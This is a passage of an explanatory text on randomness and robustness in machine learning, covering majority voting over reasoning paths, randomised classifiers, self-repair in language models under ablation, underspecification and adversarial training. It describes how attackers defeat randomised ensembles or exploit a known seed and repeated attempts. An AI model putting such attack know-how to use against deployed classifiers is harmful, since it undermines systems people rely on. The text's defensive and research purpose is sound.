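Suppose instead that two thirds of the questions are easy, with each path right 90% of the time, and one third contain a trap, with each path right only 30% of the time and the wrong paths agreeing. A single path is again right 70% of the time, and ρ is about 0.38. Five votes raise accuracy to 72%, but very many votes lower it to 67%, because the majority is then wrong on nearly every trap question. In the copying model, a large vote could have reached 89% with the same correlation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the general point that a measured failure rate and correlation only bound the accuracy of a large vote.

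The same paper compares many parallel paths with one longer path on the same computing budget. In its mathematical model, the parallel paths do better when the correlation between their failures is 0 or 0.2, and the longer path does better when it is 0.5 or 0.8. An engineer therefore needs to know how often the paths fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate for independent paths. Its formula reduces an error rate of e to eᵐ with m paths, which is the chance that all of them are wrong. For five paths and a 30% error rate, that is 0.24%. A majority vote among the five would fail 16% of the time, so the formula suits a system that can recognise one correct path among several, rather than one that only counts votes. The paper also cites evidence that voting helps less as a model's single-path accuracy improves.

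Newer models that reason at length before answering may repeat the same mistakes more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. If reasoning made no difference, all ten would come out that way about one time in a thousand. When the models did not have to choose from a list of answers, they gave 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off.

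Weighting answers by the model's confidence did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority. Another remedy is to let a further check overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers such a check corrects separately from the right answers it spoils. A check that corrects eleven answers in a hundred and spoils nine improves accuracy by two percentage points, but changes at least twenty answers that a user might have expected to stay the same.

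### Randomness against an opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, randomness helps for a different reason. A player who always chooses rock loses every round once her opponent notices. If she picks each move at random with equal probability, she wins, draws and loses equally often on average, whatever her opponent does. As with the car that picks one of four roads at random, knowing her method doesn't help her opponent unless he sees her choice first. A rule for choosing at random like this is called a *mixed strategy*.

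The probabilities also have to be right. If she chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

Each round is still unpredictable because there is no vote, but over 100 rounds her wins minus her losses will usually be between −16 and 16.

### The dispute over randomised classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier should use a mixed strategy against an attacker who alters pictures to fool it. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that it should. They start with one classifier, work out the best attack on it, and train a second to resist that attack. The system then picks one of the two at random for each picture. An attack designed for one classifier tends to fail against the other,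 so it succeeds only part of the time.

Their theorem states that for any deterministic classifier, some such mixture does better in the worst case. It assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering pictures, so he leaves alone those he can't get misclassified, and that he doesn't randomise his own attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) allows both sides to randomise and proves that they always have strategies from which neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching.

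Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Under attack, the mixture was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked pictures. On unaltered pictures it was less accurate than the single classifier, at 80% compared with 83%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this advantage came from testing with a weak attack. That attack moved each picture in a direction that combined the best attacks on the two classifiers. Suppose a move of 0.9 east fools one classifier, a move of 0.9 north fools the other, and the attacker may move a distance of 1. Moving north-east takes the picture only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither classifier. Moving due east fools the mixture half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that considers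 the classifiers one by one. Against it, the mixture did worse than the single classifier on all five network designs they tried.

Their experiments undermine the reported gain but not the theorem, which only says that a better mixture exists. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when mixing helps:

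error of the mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average matching penny gap

The *matching penny gap* is named after a coin game similar to rock-paper-scissors. For each picture, it is the share of the mixture that an attacker could fool using a separate change for each classifier, minus the largest share he could fool with a single change. In the compass example, he could fool either classifier but not both with the same change, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If every change that fools one classifier also fools the other, the gap is zero and mixing doesn't help.

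Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that with only two labels, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. Suppose the labels are "cat" and "dog", and the attacker can fool either classifier on any picture, but never both at once. A random choice between them is wrong half the time. A fixed rule could answer "cat" whenever at least one classifier does. The attacker can then make the rule fail on every picture of a dog but on none of a cat. If 60% of the pictures show cats, the rule is wrong on 40%, which beats the random choice. If cats and dogs are equally common, the two tie.

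The fixed rule may be more complicated than the classifiers it combines. In one of the paper's examples, no classifier with a straight boundary achieves an error rate lower than 1/3 under attack, but an even mixture of two such classifiers achieves 1/4. To match that without randomness, an engineer would have to allow a boundary that isn't straight.

The proof fails with three or more labels. Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally far apart, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same intermediate picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each intermediate picture a single label. If it labels both of the cat's intermediate pictures "cat", it always gets the cat right, but the attacker can make it misclassify the dog and the fox. No other choice of labels does better, so its error is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the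 two possible labels is wrong half the time on each animal, so its error is 1/2.

With two labels, such a triangle of conflicts is impossible, because two of the three animals would share a label and would not compete. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, by Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, including Pinot (2025), identifies three conditions that data must meet for randomness to help, and constructs cases in which it helps considerably. The analysis covers data made up of separate points, so how often collections of real pictures meet the conditions still has to be measured.

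### What a fixed seed restores

The methods differ in what they leave an observer unable to foresee.

| Method | Hard to foresee | Easier to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The label of one noisy copy | The label of any picture within the certified radius |
| Self-consistency | The steps of each reasoning path | The final answer on a repeated run, if one answer has a clear lead |
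| Mixed strategy | The next move and the result of the next round | The average result over many rounds |
| Randomised classifier | Whether a particular attack will succeed | The share of attacks that will succeed |

Smoothing and self-consistency combine the results of many random steps before giving an answer. A mixed strategy and a randomised classifier act on a single random choice, so their results are steady only on average.

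An engineer can remove the variation between runs by fixing the seed. A smoothing program then adds the same noise to a given picture every time, and a language model writes the same paths for a given prompt, provided the software also does its additions in the same order. This makes the system *repeatable*, which helps anyone investigating a mistake or checking a published result.

Fixing the random seed makes the system predictable only to someone who has a copy of it, the seed and the exact input, and who can run it beforehand. A user with a new question gains nothing, as with deterministic output at temperature zero. If the answer is a majority vote among five independent paths, each right 70% of the time, the user can still only forecast an 84% chance that it is correct. Even changing one word in yesterday's prompt may lead to quite different steps, because the same random numbers then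 apply to different choices.

A randomised classifier can stay robust when its random numbers are fixed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method in which an engineer draws several sets of random numbers once and keeps them, and the classifier always returns the majority label they produce. The number of sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, and the error under attack stays closely related to that of the original classifier. But the majority vote reliably preserves an answer only if most draws agree on it. In the example of the cat, the dog and the fox, the draws are evenly split, and no deterministic classifier can match the coin toss.

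A fixed seed also helps an attacker who learns it, because he can run the system in advance and prepare his attack for whichever classifier it will pick. Dbouk and Shanbhag stress that the attacker must have no influence over the random choice, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume in their analysis that he doesn't know it.

If the system draws new random numbers for every attempt, an attacker can keep submitting the same picture until it works. If an altered picture fools the system half the time, he has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. With a fixed, secret seed for each picture, repeating the same attempt would be useless, although he could alter the picture slightly to get a new draw. The seed would let an auditor reproduce the system's decisions, but it would also let an attacker predict them, so the system's owner has to control who can see it.

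## How the same output can come from different internal processing

A trained network can reach the same answer by different internal routes even when nothing in it is random. Researchers found this while studying what the parts of language models do. Their usual method is *ablation*, switching off or replacing one part and measuring how the output changes. If a model can no longer complete "The capital of France is" without one part, that part was probably important. But if the output barely changes, either the part did little or other parts made up for its loss.

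Suppose part A of a model adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes A, a later part, B, adds 2 points more than before, so the score drops by only 1. Someone who measured only the drop would conclude that A contributed 1 point. Researchers call the 3 points A's *direct effect* and the 1 point its *total effect*. The difference of 2 points is due to *self-repair*, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

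### Measuring a part's contribution

The language models in these experiments are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words. It also contains a block of thousands of simple units called neurons, which work on one position in the text at a time. The heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total that passes up through the stack. After the last layer, the model rescales this total to a standard size (*normalisation*) and converts it into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

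Because the parts' outputs are added together, a researcher can calculate each part's direct contribution to a token's score from a single run of the intact model. To measure a part's total effect, she has to remove it and run the rest of the model again. She can replace the part's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text. The last method, *resample ablation*, usually disturbs the later layers less than zeros do, because the replacement values are closer in size to those the layers normally receive.

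### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a smaller relative of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, and recorded the score of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

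The researchers expected the total effect of a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, they removed the attention heads of layer 18, and those of layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Neuron blocks in some late layers, which lower the score of the leading token in the intact model, lowered it less once an attention layer that supported the token was removed. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

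The compensation was easier to predict in some layers than in others. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated, so someone who had measured only the intact model could have predicted the response to losing that layer quite well. In the early layers, the direct effect was little help in predicting compensation.

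*Dropout* may increase self-repair but isn't necessary for it. This training method switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step, so the network cannot come to depend on any one of them. Researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI trained with dropout, suggested dropout as the cause. But DeepMind later found the Hydra effect in a model it had trained without dropout or any similar method.

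McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a conjecture. Training might occasionally damage part of the network by accident, and a network with some redundancy would then lose less accuracy. Redundancy would therefore help during training even if it had no use afterwards.

### Uneven repair

DeepMind's experiment removed whole layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used general text, up to a million tokens of it for some models. They found self-repair in several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They define it as

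self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Average repair was usually incomplete, and the amount varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda had thought that the noise in earlier results might come from removing too much at once, but it persisted when they removed one head at a time. They reject simple rules such as "the model repairs 70% of every late head". Such an average is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen on a particular prompt.

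They identified two mechanisms. One is normalisation, which involves no response from any other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shrinks the running total, because the outputs of different parts tend to point in similar directions. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor afterwards, and no other part responds, the score changes by

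(S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale makes up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as rough. The effect's size also depends on how the researcher removes the head. For one head in a small Pythia model, the rescaling raised the remaining scores on 91% of the tokens they examined when they used resample ablation, and on all of them when they used zero ablation.

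The other mechanism is called *anti-erasure*. Some neurons partly cancel the contribution of an earlier head. If the head adds 1 point and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

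Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out, so a list of the top few gives an incomplete account. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation puts a network into internal states that real text might never produce. Some of what looks like repair may be a by-product of those states.

### Backups and brakes

The toy case allows two quite different explanations. Part B may be a backup that adds nothing while A is present and 2 points when A is missing. Or it may be a brake that subtracts 2 points while A is present and nothing when A is missing. Removing A alone cannot tell them apart, but further removals can:

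| Parts present | Score if B is a backup | Score if B is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If part B is a backup for part A, removing B from the intact model changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring individual parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish an idle backup from a part that does nothing. They instead measure each candidate's effect with and without A, and look for parts whose effect grows when A is removed.

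Gong and colleagues tested this on the task where researchers first found backup heads. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and must complete it with "Anna". Three *name-mover* heads contribute most to copying the right name to the output. When the team removed all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team held these eight at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were compensating for part of the loss.

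Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The response also depended on which heads were missing. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal damaged the output by a similar amount, the figure dropped to 40%, which is no better than guessing. The evidence is thinner outside this well-studied case. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

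Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is the release of a brake that was already on. Instead of simply removing a signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. They report that a later part's contribution E follows a straight line:

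E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. The brake in the toy case has own = 0 and γ = −2, so it contributes −2 at full signal and 0 without it. The apparent backup also fits a line, with own = 2 and γ = −2. It looks idle in the intact model because its support for the answer and its opposition to A cancel exactly. According to this line, it would contribute 1 at half signal, while a true switch would contribute nothing until A was completely gone.

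Ahmad and colleagues tested the prediction on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons and fitted a line to each later part's response at signal strengths of 1, 0 and −1. They then compared the lines with the responses measured at ½ and −½, and the median error was 9% of a part's range. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. The size of a part's slope was also related to how closely its weights matched those of the changed neurons, so an engineer could partly predict the slope without running the model.

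If the law holds widely, self-repair is more predictable than Rushing and Nanda thought, at least to someone with full access to the network. The evidence so far comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and from parts the researchers chose because their weights were visibly connected with words for truth or falsehood. They claim a straight-line relationship only within the signal's normal range, and replacing an output with zeros can push the signal outside that range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven worked against the signal.

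Experiments by Gong and colleagues partly support this view. Their eight backups were already contributing in the intact model, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed one name-mover after another. The experiments don't show that every backup in every model behaves this way.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the compensation in GPT-2 XL by source. When ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed, compensation came to 0.97 points. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had been suppressing the answer, 0.51 from other parts that contributed more than before, and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation. With twenty or more heads removed, the extra contributions were at least twice as large as the released suppression. Released suppression therefore cannot explain all the compensation, although the parts that contributed more might also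 respond linearly.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap, because swapping one signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the running total the way removing a head does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports self-repair after damage that is more ordinary than the artificial removal of a whole head. Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. When the researchers rounded the weights of selected heads in a Pythia model to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings, other parts of the model again made up for some of the loss.

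Further training can strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one name-mover head while the model was trained further on the name task, and found that self-repair for that head increased. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backups may be responsible, but does not test either explanation.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one whole layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped two adjacent layers, without retraining the models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' accuracy in predicting the next token. Models with more layers withstood the changes better.

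The first layer was an exception, since deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. These middle layers can apparently do much of their processing in either order, which would be impossible if each one needed the finished output of the layer before it.

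One possible explanation is that when a layer is missing, the running total passes to the next layer without the missing layer's addition, so information still has many shorter routes through the network. Lad and colleagues suggest that training builds a collection of these routes, whose contributions combine somewhat like votes. Earlier research on image networks supports this idea. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), that research found that networks with bypasses around their layers tolerate the loss of a layer even when trained without dropping layers, whereas networks without bypasses do not.

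Rushing and Nanda discuss a related idea, *iterative inference*, in which each layer improves on a draft answer held in the running total. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one normally doing it and leaving a sign that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the sign, and a later head does the job instead. As support, Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name-movers copy names on other kinds of text. But some basic heads, such as those that find the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes, so the idea cannot describe the whole network.

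The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, while summarisation remains largely stable. The layers whose removal did this damage were in different places in different models. Small changes probably accumulate over a long answer. If a pruned model had a 95% chance of reproducing each of the original model's tokens, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 50-token calculation exactly only about 8% of the time. Changing a digit in a calculation usually does more harm than changing a word in a summary, which may do none.

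A test's format can also affect whether it reveals a change inside a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions that language models could answer both in their own words and from a list of options. After researchers removed parts of the models, the models often still picked the right option but no longer produced the answer without the list. In those cases, a multiple-choice test alone would have shown no change.

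### Networks that differ only in their seed

Separate training runs of a network can also produce the same output through different internal processing. A random seed sets each run's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how several Pythia models with different seeds learned to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". In every run of one model size, the three attention heads most responsible for this ability changed during training. In one run, the ability survived a setback in training, while the neurons behind it became less concentrated and later concentrated again. Testing only the model's grammar would not have revealed either change.

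Such differences can affect results once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). D'Amour and Heller describe this as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those that training enforces (*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, 2021).

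To measure the gap, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million pictures, and gave 30 copies their final training with different random starting values. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on heavily altered versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

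| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If their scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the copies would classify between 17% and 22% of the pixelated pictures correctly. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no clear relation to accuracy on pixelated ones, so an engineer could not have used it to pick out the better copies beforehand.

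Even copies with the same score need not give the same answers. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least

2 × 0.759 × 0.241 ≈ 37%

of the pictures, so the copies shared many of their mistakes. On ObjectNet, their scores were nearly identical but they disagreed on 51% of the pictures. Someone could therefore forecast a new copy's overall score to within about half a percentage point, and still not know how it would label a particular picture.

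These copies disagree on some pictures, so they must differ internally. Testing outputs on more kinds of picture can reveal some internal differences but can't prove that there are none, because copies that work differently can still give the same outputs.

### Whether robustness causes the redundancy

Self-repair resembles the thermostat's adjustments to the weather, except that nobody designed these language models to survive the loss of attention heads, which never happens in ordinary use. Ablation removes part of the network without changing outside conditions or introducing faults in the data, so a network that withstands it may still fail on a misspelt question or a blurred picture.

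These experiments show that output can stay steady while the internal routes to it change, but not that one causes the other. Both might result from a design in which every part adds to a running total. Some of the steadiness comes from normalisation, which model designers include for other reasons. Frank's hypothesis that a system good at correcting errors puts less pressure on its individual parts would also fit the redundancy, but none of these experiments tested it.

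The seed experiment does not support a simple link between robustness and internal variety either. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on altered pictures, yet its copies disagreed with one another less often, on 6% of ordinary pictures and 25% of those in ObjectNet. This comparison isn't a fair test of the opposite claim, because all the BiT copies had the same earlier training and so began with much in common.

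How predictable the processing is also depends on who is predicting it. An engineer who has the parameters and input of an intact network with a fixed method of calculation can compute every internal value. Self-repair mainly misleads someone who measures parts one at a time and then predicts the effect of removing one. For example, an engineer who wants to disable an unwanted ability might remove the heads that seem responsible, but other heads might then restore part of it. She would do better to test the altered model directly than to rely on her measurements of the intact one.

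To show that robustness causes redundancy, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without pressure to withstand disturbances and compare how many backups each contains. The nearest comparison in these studies is between GPT-2 and Pythia. Lad and colleagues found GPT-2 more robust to the loss of a layer and suspect that dropout increased its redundancy. But a GPT-2 layer also has fewer parameters than a Pythia layer, so deleting one removes less of the network. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

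## Whether training for robustness makes a model harder to understand

Researchers have often trained the same image classifier in two ways, once on ordinary pictures and once to withstand small changes designed to fool it. Comparing the two versions shows how training for robustness affects a network, but the findings seem to conflict. Robust networks need more parameters, but people often find it easier to recognise what these networks respond to.

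Part of the conflict comes from the phrase "harder to understand", which can mean that a model is larger, that people cannot recognise its *features* (the patterns its internal units respond to), or that they cannot foresee its failures. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a large model may have recognisable features, and a model with recognisable features may still fail without warning.

### Training on the worst small change

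An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial training* prepares a model for such inputs by training it on the worst small change to each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its aim as

min 𝔼[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the minimum over θ and the maximum over all δ in S

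Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a picture and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel's brightness by more than ε.

In each round of training, a program starts from a randomly altered copy of the picture and calculates for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting picture.

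Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around single pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This makes it less likely that the attack missed a much worse change, but doesn't rule it out. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was right more than 89% of the time. The figure for CIFAR-10 was 46%.

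They concluded that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. To see why, suppose a classifier uses two measurements and is trained on cats at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and a dog at (2, 0). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.6, each animal can end up anywhere in a square with sides of 1.2 centred on its original point. The cats' squares reach down to 0.4 and the dog's reaches up to 0.6, so no straight line can separate the cats from the dog. The boundary has to bend upwards over the dog, and a bent boundary takes more parameters to describe.

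*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputes the advice to use larger networks. It argues that much of the capacity in Mądry and colleagues' networks went unused, and that surplus capacity makes a model less robust.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a more general link between robustness and model size. They measure robustness by a function's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A function with a low constant is smooth, so small changes to its input cannot change its output much.

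A model usually needs about n parameters to fit n data points, just as n equations usually need n unknowns. According to the *universal law of robustness*, fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For a model f with p parameters, the law is roughly

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p)

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise in the data and the closeness of the fit. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. A model with 60,000 parameters might fit them, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about √784, or 28. To bring the constant down to about 1, an engineer would need 60,000 × 784 parameters, or about 47 million.

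The proof relies on noise in the labels. Under a condition called *isoperimetry*, which bell-curve data in many dimensions satisfy, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs. A single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a chance of about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n noisy labels. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

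Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data "highly speculative". The pixels of a handwritten digit do not vary independently, so the law should probably use an *effective dimension* much smaller than 784. They put it between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement from 47 million parameters to between one and ten million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. That is much nearer to the law's figure than to 60,000, but the range for the effective dimension is so wide that a rough match is easy to get.

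The exact theorem is also much weaker than the simplified formula. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which extends the law to other kinds of data and models, gives explicit constants, including a factor of at most 1/512. For MNIST and 60,000 parameters, this lowers the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant from 28 to below 0.06, if the constant in the isoperimetry condition is 1. The law is better evidence of how the required network size grows with the data than of how large a particular network must be.

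Some of the assumptions behind Bubeck and Sellke's law may be unnecessary. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to data that do not satisfy isoperimetry. But the original law applies only to a model whose training error is below the noise level in the data, so an engineer can avoid it by stopping training before that point. Training a large network and then copying its behaviour into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because it covers the small network as well.

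All this evidence concerns size, and a large model can still be easy to explain. To show that n × d parameters are about enough, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training picture with its label and places a smooth bump around each one. For MNIST it would have 47.1 million parameters but no hidden features, and anyone could explain an answer by pointing to the stored picture that produced it. The function would be of little use on a new picture far from all the stored ones.

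### Clues that survive an attack

Robust training can even reduce the number of clues a model depends on. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong clue equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak clues, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

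Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. Each clue is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 against the label can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same shift cannot reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

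The robust classifier depends on one feature instead of 10,000, and it's less accurate on unaltered data. Like the policies that were penalized for each bit of information they used, it withstands bad data by ignoring details. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this task. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

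Linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens in MNIST showed a similar pattern. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the answer, whereas the robust one gave those pixels none.

Tsipras and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the loss in deeper networks and displayed the results as pictures. With adversarially trained networks, the influential pixels traced edges and other parts of the object that a person would notice, while with ordinary networks they looked like random speckle. The researchers call these experiments exploratory.

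They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger changes than those used in training. The altered pictures that fooled an ordinary network looked to people like noisy versions of the original. Those that fooled a robust network often looked like the category the network wrongly chose. For example, a picture of a dog that the network labelled "cat" had taken on features of a cat. A person could see why the network made the mistake, and might have made it too.

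### Looking inside a robust network

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) examined the last layer before the label in ResNet-50 classifiers. This layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. They took two unrelated pictures and adjusted the pixels of the first until its representation nearly matched the second's.

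With an ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked almost the same as before, even though its representation now closely matched that of a completely different picture. With a robust network, the adjusted picture resembled the second one. The researchers could not closely match the second representation while keeping the first picture nearly unchanged, even when they allowed changes much larger than those used in training.

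Engstrom and colleagues then chose single numbers in the representation and adjusted pictures to make each number as large as possible. In robust networks this produced recognisable patterns, and increasing a given number produced the same kind of pattern whichever picture they started from. Unadjusted pictures that made the number large also contained that pattern. In ordinary networks the results were usually meaningless to people.

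These findings are about readability and rest largely on the researchers' own judgement of what the pictures resembled. Robust training may produce recognisable features because of the changes people choose to train against. Both groups point out that people ignore tiny changes in pixel brightness, so a network trained to ignore them shares that trait with human vision. Training against another disturbance, such as a corrupted column in a table of hospital records, might not have the same effect.

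### Features that share neurons

Newer research has tried to explain this readability through *superposition*, a way for a network to store more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns overlap, which causes little trouble as long as only a few features are active at once. But a single neuron may then respond to whiskers, wheels and handwriting, which makes its role hard to describe.

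An attacker can also exploit overlap between features. Suppose the feature for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising one of the others by 0.1 adds 0.01 to "wheel", but raising all 50 by the same amount adds 0.5. If this is how attacks work, a network can become more robust by reducing the overlap, and its neurons should then be easier to interpret.

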